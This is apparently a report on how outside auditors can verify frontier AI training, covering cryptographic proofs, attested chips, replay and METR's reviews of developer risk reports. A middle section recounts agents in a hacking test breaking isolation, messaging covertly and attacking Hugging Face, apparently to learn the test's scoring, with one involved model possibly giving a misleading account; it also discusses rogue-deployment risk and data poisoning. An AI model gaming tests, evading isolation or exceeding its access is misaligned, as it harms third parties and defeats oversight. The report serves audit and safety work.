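| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A model's loss on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit, once | Under 0.5 seconds |

Training can be faster to prove for simpler networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system called zkDL that proves each training step in less than a second for a network with 10 million parameters.

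The largest model with a proved training step has 13 billion parameters, according to a survey by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only some small added matrices. Proving a step of pretraining, which changes every weight, would be harder.

Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a calculation costs at least 10,000 times as much as doing it. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times as much. At those rates, proving a single step of the example run would cost between $6.7 million and $337 million, and proving the whole run would cost at least $6.7 trillion.

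Another limitation is that most of these systems convert the model's numbers to whole numbers and prove a calculation on those. The result is close to the GPU's but not identical, so the proof doesn't show that the developer's chips performed the recorded steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this mismatch acceptable for running a finished model but not for verifying training.

### Proving the result instead of the training

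*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove training by proving only the finished model's performance. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. The developer can't change the weights after seeing the text, so it can't tailor the model to the test. The auditor can also ask for proofs of other scores, such as the difference in loss between two groups of texts.

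This would let an auditor check a reported loss without seeing the weights or any token probabilities. At 512 tokens per proof, a test on a million tokens takes about 2,000 proofs. For a 13-billion-parameter model, these would take about three days on one A100, the older Nvidia chip that Liang and colleagues used. Committing to the example model's trillion weights would take another day and a half, if commitment time keeps growing in proportion to model size.

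However, Liang and colleagues added up separate timings for the main operations, using made-up numbers in place of real weights, rather than timing a complete proof for a real model. The method also shows nothing about how the developer trained the model, so a developer that had stolen the weights could pass just as easily.

### A proposal for proving frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the enormous computational overhead comes from how researchers build these proofs, and that a different design could avoid it. The developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. A device on the network would independently hash the traffic between machines. The auditor would randomly select training steps and values computed within them, and the developer would prove that those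 values follow from the committed inputs under the same floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs use.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $13 million to $67 million for the example run. It would also hide the model's design, whose exposure Baker and colleagues had listed as a drawback of such proofs.

Most of this is still a plan. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. They call proving the gradient calculation for a network with at least a million parameters the riskiest of these. They presumably mean with real GPU arithmetic, since other systems have already done this with whole numbers. Their first version leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

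Because such a proof checks only a random sample, it can miss rare errors. Checking 4,605 random numbers will almost certainly reveal an error that affects 1% of all the numbers. If the error affected only one number in 80,000, the same check would find it about 6% of the time.

With any of these proofs, the auditor still has to trust the proof software and the mathematics behind it. Liao's and Liang's systems depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve, and a large enough quantum computer could solve it.

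### Attested hardware

Attested hardware would give the auditor a record of the training signed by the chips that ran it. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the program it is running. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the program also hashes its data and weights, the signed record can show which inputs a genuine chip used and what it produced.

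Signing takes far less computation than generating a zero-knowledge proof. Cai and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 3%, but only on a single chip. Training on thousands of chips would probably slow down more, because the chips also have to encrypt the data they exchange.

In return, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of every chip. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the key from even one GPU could use it to sign false records, which would destroy the guarantee. The most likely attacker is the developer, which owns the chips and can take them apart. If each of 100,000 chips had a one-in-a-million chance of having its key extracted, there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one key would be extracted.

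Only a few companies make these chips, and a government in an international agreement may not trust another country's suppliers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips designed specifically for verification to take six to ten years to develop and install.

### What an exact record can't settle

Even if an auditor replayed every step of a run and every hash matched, the data could still be harmful. The 250 poisoned documents could be in the declared dataset, perhaps because someone posted them on a website that the developer copied, and the replay would reproduce the backdoor exactly. Donaghy and colleagues argue that an exact audit lets people know for certain which biases a model may have picked up, but somebody would still have to find those biases in the 332 million documents of Open-1B's dataset and work out how they affected the model.

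Hashes can't show that the developer described the data or its purpose truthfully. If a developer calls a set of conversations "safety training", replay can confirm that the run used those conversations, but people have to read them to judge whether the name fits. The developer may also have trained several models with different random seeds and released the one that behaved as it wanted. The record of the released model's training run would be accurate even if it left out the others.

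Honest mistakes would also pass an exact replay. If an auditor had replayed Claude Fable 5's training exactly, using Anthropic's buggy dataset, the copy would have had the same fault and the hashes would have matched.

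## Planning an audit on a limited budget

Nobody can yet replay a frontier training run exactly or prove cryptographically how it was done, so an auditor hired in 2026 has to combine cheaper checks. The choice of checks depends as much on the developer's cooperation as on money. So far, outsiders have mostly read documents, analysed records and queried finished models.

### What developers have let outsiders see

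METR did most of the published work in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using the unredacted text and other internal material. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%. Anthropic also followed up with five people whose first answers implied more risk, which METR thought could bias the result downwards. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence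 was inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own earlier tests and months of public use.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made it highly robust against countermeasures. The companies couldn't veto the report, but each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its private information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions, such as which redactions to resist.

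OpenAI brought in outsiders after a breach in July 2026. It was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym, and about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages when they should have been isolated. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

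The researchers had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, so the researchers couldn't query it or repeat its attempts. Goyal and colleagues note that this was the only outside investigation, and that the breach didn't trigger California's mandatory reporting rules.

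The researchers found a way to test whether a developer's records are complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could have missed less conspicuous participants. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the agents' message board. The researchers drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor could test a developer's list of training runs in the same way, by drawing jobs at random from the cluster's scheduling records and checking whether they are on the list.

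The volume of text was harder to handle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, using about $400,000 in free credits. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that its account was misleading.

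Access to Anthropic varied widely over the following months. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mostly from information Anthropic supplied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August risk report. By contrast, METR had high access for its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes more than eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, METR agreed that the risk in July had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

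| Engagement | Material the outsiders saw | What they ran themselves | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| February risk report, research section | Internal supplement, survey questions, written answers | No new tests; METR drew on its earlier ones | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models with raw reasoning, private information from four companies | METR's own tests | Redaction, silent withdrawal |
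| Hugging Face breach | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, talks with nine researchers | AI analysis of the records | Redaction |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | A few tests during ten business days of access | Review and editing |
| August risk report, misalignment section | The internal report | Nothing | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Research speed at Anthropic | Data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use; about 15 interviews | Mostly data analysis | Redaction of most of the key evidence |

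Outside evaluators' access is still widening. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR also lists a three-week stress test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, which revealed several new vulnerabilities. But none of these engagements is known to have included replaying any part of a training run.

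### What the new rules guarantee

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the published deadlines concerns what the auditor may see, so a company could apparently keep its promise by hiring someone who reads a single internal report.

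Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. The article lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the developer's compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough to establish it. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

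These powers belong to the Commission, so a private auditor has them only if the Commission appoints it. Article 92 also doesn't require a developer to save the state of training at random steps or publish hashes in advance. Unless the developer has done so voluntarily, the Commission's experts will have the same limits as any auditor who arrives after the run.

### How much honesty an audit assumes

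Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor assumes | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | Any deliberate concealment |
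| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the areas sampled are typical | Undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring, compromised chips, collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The verification tools and the cryptography are sound, even if the company cheats | Entirely new ways to cheat |

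Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's document reviews fit level 1. Its autumn work at Anthropic looks closer to level 2 because it lasted months and drew on internal data and interviews.

One audit can provide different levels of assurance for different claims. With early preparation, an auditor can check the declared pretraining run without trusting the developer very much, but may still have to take the developer's word that there were no other runs.

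### A $7 million audit

A budget of $7 million is about 1% of the cost of the example run. The plan below assumes seven specialists for a year at $250,000 each, and the usual compute prices.

| Item | Auditor involved from the start | Auditor who arrives after release |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $1.75 million | $1.75 million |
| Tuned ladder of proxy runs | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Small-scale test of the data filter | $0.44 million | $0.44 million |
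| Tests of the finished model and 50 checkpoints | $0.30 million | $0.30 million |
| Reduced data test on every segment | $0.55 million | $0.55 million |
| Searching the data, and reading logs and rollouts with AI | $0.40 million | $0.40 million |
| Three replays, covering two full segments | $2.02 million | $2.02 million |
| Replays of 300 single steps | $0.20 million | Not possible |
| Loss check at the start of each segment | Not needed | $0.23 million |
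| Reserve | $0.34 million | $0.31 million |

For the reduced data test, the auditor runs the memorization test on a sample of 49 million tokens per segment. This is ten times as many as in the GPT-2 experiment, to allow for the example run's larger batches. The reading budget is about what METR used on 1,300 transcripts, so the auditor can closely study only a small sample of the rollouts.

Replaying single steps is the best value in the plan. It gives the auditor a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1% of the run, for a tenth of the price of replaying the full segments. Replaying two segments drawn at random would give only a 2% chance. For the $2 million cost of the full segments, the auditor could replay 3,000 more single steps, but the developer would have to store another 84 petabytes of training states.

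Replaying full segments is still useful for following up suspicions. The data test, which covers the whole run, may show that one segment doesn't match its stated data. Choi and colleagues' evidence that replay catches small undisclosed additions also comes from whole segments. The auditor should replay one randomly chosen segment twice, to see how far honest repeats differ, and use the third replay on the most suspicious segment.

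The ladder is easier to give up. It can't detect that half the training data was missing, and if the replays succeed, they give the auditor better evidence about the recipe. The ladder does provide an independent check on the reported loss, and the auditor can use its small models to test whether new benchmark questions are harder than old ones. With only $3 million, the auditor could drop the ladder, the filter test and the full segments, and hire five people instead of seven.

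### What to arrange before training starts

Several of these checks are possible only if the developer prepares for them. Before the first step of training, the two sides need to settle:

- the claims, a pass/fail rule for each, and the right to publish. The developer can remove trade secrets but can't veto a finding, and the auditor can say when a redaction affects a conclusion.
- hashes of the data, code and settings, with the starting weights and data order derived from the data
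- the public lottery that selects single steps, and 8.4 petabytes of storage for the states it selects
- the post-training log, including each grader's exact input and every fix that staff try
- access to the cluster's scheduling records, so that the auditor can test the list of runs for gaps
- a secure cluster with the same type of chip. The plan needs about 2.3 million H100-hours, or roughly three months on 1,000 H100s.

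The work can then go in this order:

1. While the developer trains the model, train the ladder and test the filter. Publish a hash of the loss forecast before the developer reports its own figure, so that nobody can accuse the auditor of adjusting it.
2. When the model is finished, check the compute figures against the chip records, measure the loss on fresh text, and test the model's abilities and behaviour. These results matter most for the decision to release it.
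3. Search the training files and run the data test on every segment.
4. Replay the 300 steps, which takes about four days.
5. Replay the full segments, which takes another six weeks.

If the developer does not want to wait for the last step, the auditor can publish interim findings that list the unfinished checks.

If hardware noise pushes one honest replay in 1,000 over the limit, an honest developer has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 replays. Repeating a step costs only $674, so the pass/fail rule should require a second failure of the same step, preferably on a different machine. If failures on different machines are independent, this lowers the chance of a false accusation to about 0.03%. If a step fails twice, the auditor should use the third full replay on the segment that contains it.

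### Arriving after release

An auditor who arrives after release can't use the single-step replays, and the developer has had the whole run to rewrite its records. The first task is to have the developer publish hashes of everything it still holds, before it learns which tests the auditor will use. The hashes make later changes detectable, but not earlier ones.

The auditor's options then depend on what the developer kept. If it saved all 1,000 checkpoints with the optimizer state, the data test and the full-segment replays are still possible. If it kept only every tenth checkpoint, the shortest stretch the auditor can replay is 10,000 steps, and a single replay would use almost the whole budget.

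The auditor can partly replace the single steps with a check on the loss log. At each checkpoint, the auditor runs the model on the next batch in the stated data order and compares the average loss with the logged figure for that step. This costs about $225 per checkpoint, since it needs no gradients. The average losses on two different batches of 80 million tokens would typically differ by at least 0.0005 nats, so a log with five decimal places should be enough to detect a wrong batch. The check would find honest mistakes, such as documentation that gives the wrong data order, but a dishonest developer could have recalculated the log to match.

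The auditor can also propose Choi and colleagues' workaround, in which the developer re-runs a few segments itself, but some developers will refuse to pay for that.

An auditor who arrives late has the advantage of evidence from real use. METR wrote in both of its spring reviews that it agreed with Anthropic partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use without serious trouble. A late auditor can examine incident reports and, with suitable privacy protection, real conversations, and can check whether customers receive the model it tested. But it still has to assume that the developer didn't falsify the training records beforehand, which limits its conclusions about training to level 2.

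### Which method can settle which claim

In this table, "confirm" means a pass strongly supports the claim for the part the auditor checked, and "refute" means a failure shows the claim is false. "Both" means the method can do either. "Weak" evidence makes the claim somewhat more or less likely, and a dash means the method provides no useful evidence. The entries assume the developer supplied genuine records.

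| Claim | Chip records | Proxy runs | Tests of the finished model | Checkpoints and post-training records | Data search and data test | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Refute | Weak | Weak | Weak | – | Both |
| Data included | – | – | Confirm | Weak | Both | Both |
| Data excluded | – | – | Refute | Weak | Both | Weak |
| Procedure followed | Weak | Weak | – | Refute | Refute | Both |
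| Abilities reached | – | Weak | Both | Weak | Weak | – |
| Cause and effect | – | Weak | Refute | Both | – | – |
| Identity | – | – | Both | – | – | – |
| No hidden objective | – | – | Refute | Refute | Weak | – |
| No undisclosed run | Refute | – | – | – | – | – |

Some of these entries have conditions. Replay covers only the declared run, and a data search covers only the listed files. An auditor can use checkpoints to determine whether a change in training caused an effect, if the change came late enough that the budget covers a branch run from just before it. To confirm the model's identity, the auditor needs hashes of the weights.

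### Wording the findings

A finding can mislead readers even if the evidence behind it is sound. Anthropic reported that none of its survey participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR suggested saying that one participant hadn't answered the question directly, and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

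Suppose that all 300 single-step replays in the example audit succeed. The auditor might be tempted to write "We verified that the developer trained the model as described." A more accurate finding would be:

> During pretraining, a public lottery drew 300 of the run's 1 million steps. We replayed each one from the developer's saved state, using the data and settings the developer had committed to before the run. All 300 matched the recorded results within the limits in Annex B. If at least 1% of the steps had fallen outside those limits, we would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. We did not replay any post-training, look for other training runs, or assess whether the data was harmful.

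The sentence about the 95% chance is essential, because an auditor who barely looked could also truthfully report finding nothing wrong. Readers may mistake the figure for the probability that the developer was honest, so the auditor should explain that it measures how sensitive the check was.

The finding should also identify the model by the hash of its weights and state what would make the result out of date, such as further fine-tuning. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Even an assessment of a new model can describe an earlier version of it. METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot.

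Auditors often believe more than they have checked, and they can report those beliefs if they keep them separate from what they verified. In its reviews, METR separately rates the developer's information, the developer's reasoning and its own agreement with each claim. METR could therefore call Anthropic's evidence inadequate and still accept the conclusion. In the example audit, the auditor might write that the replays support the developer's account of pretraining, and that staff interviews suggest there were no other large runs, though no technical check confirmed this.
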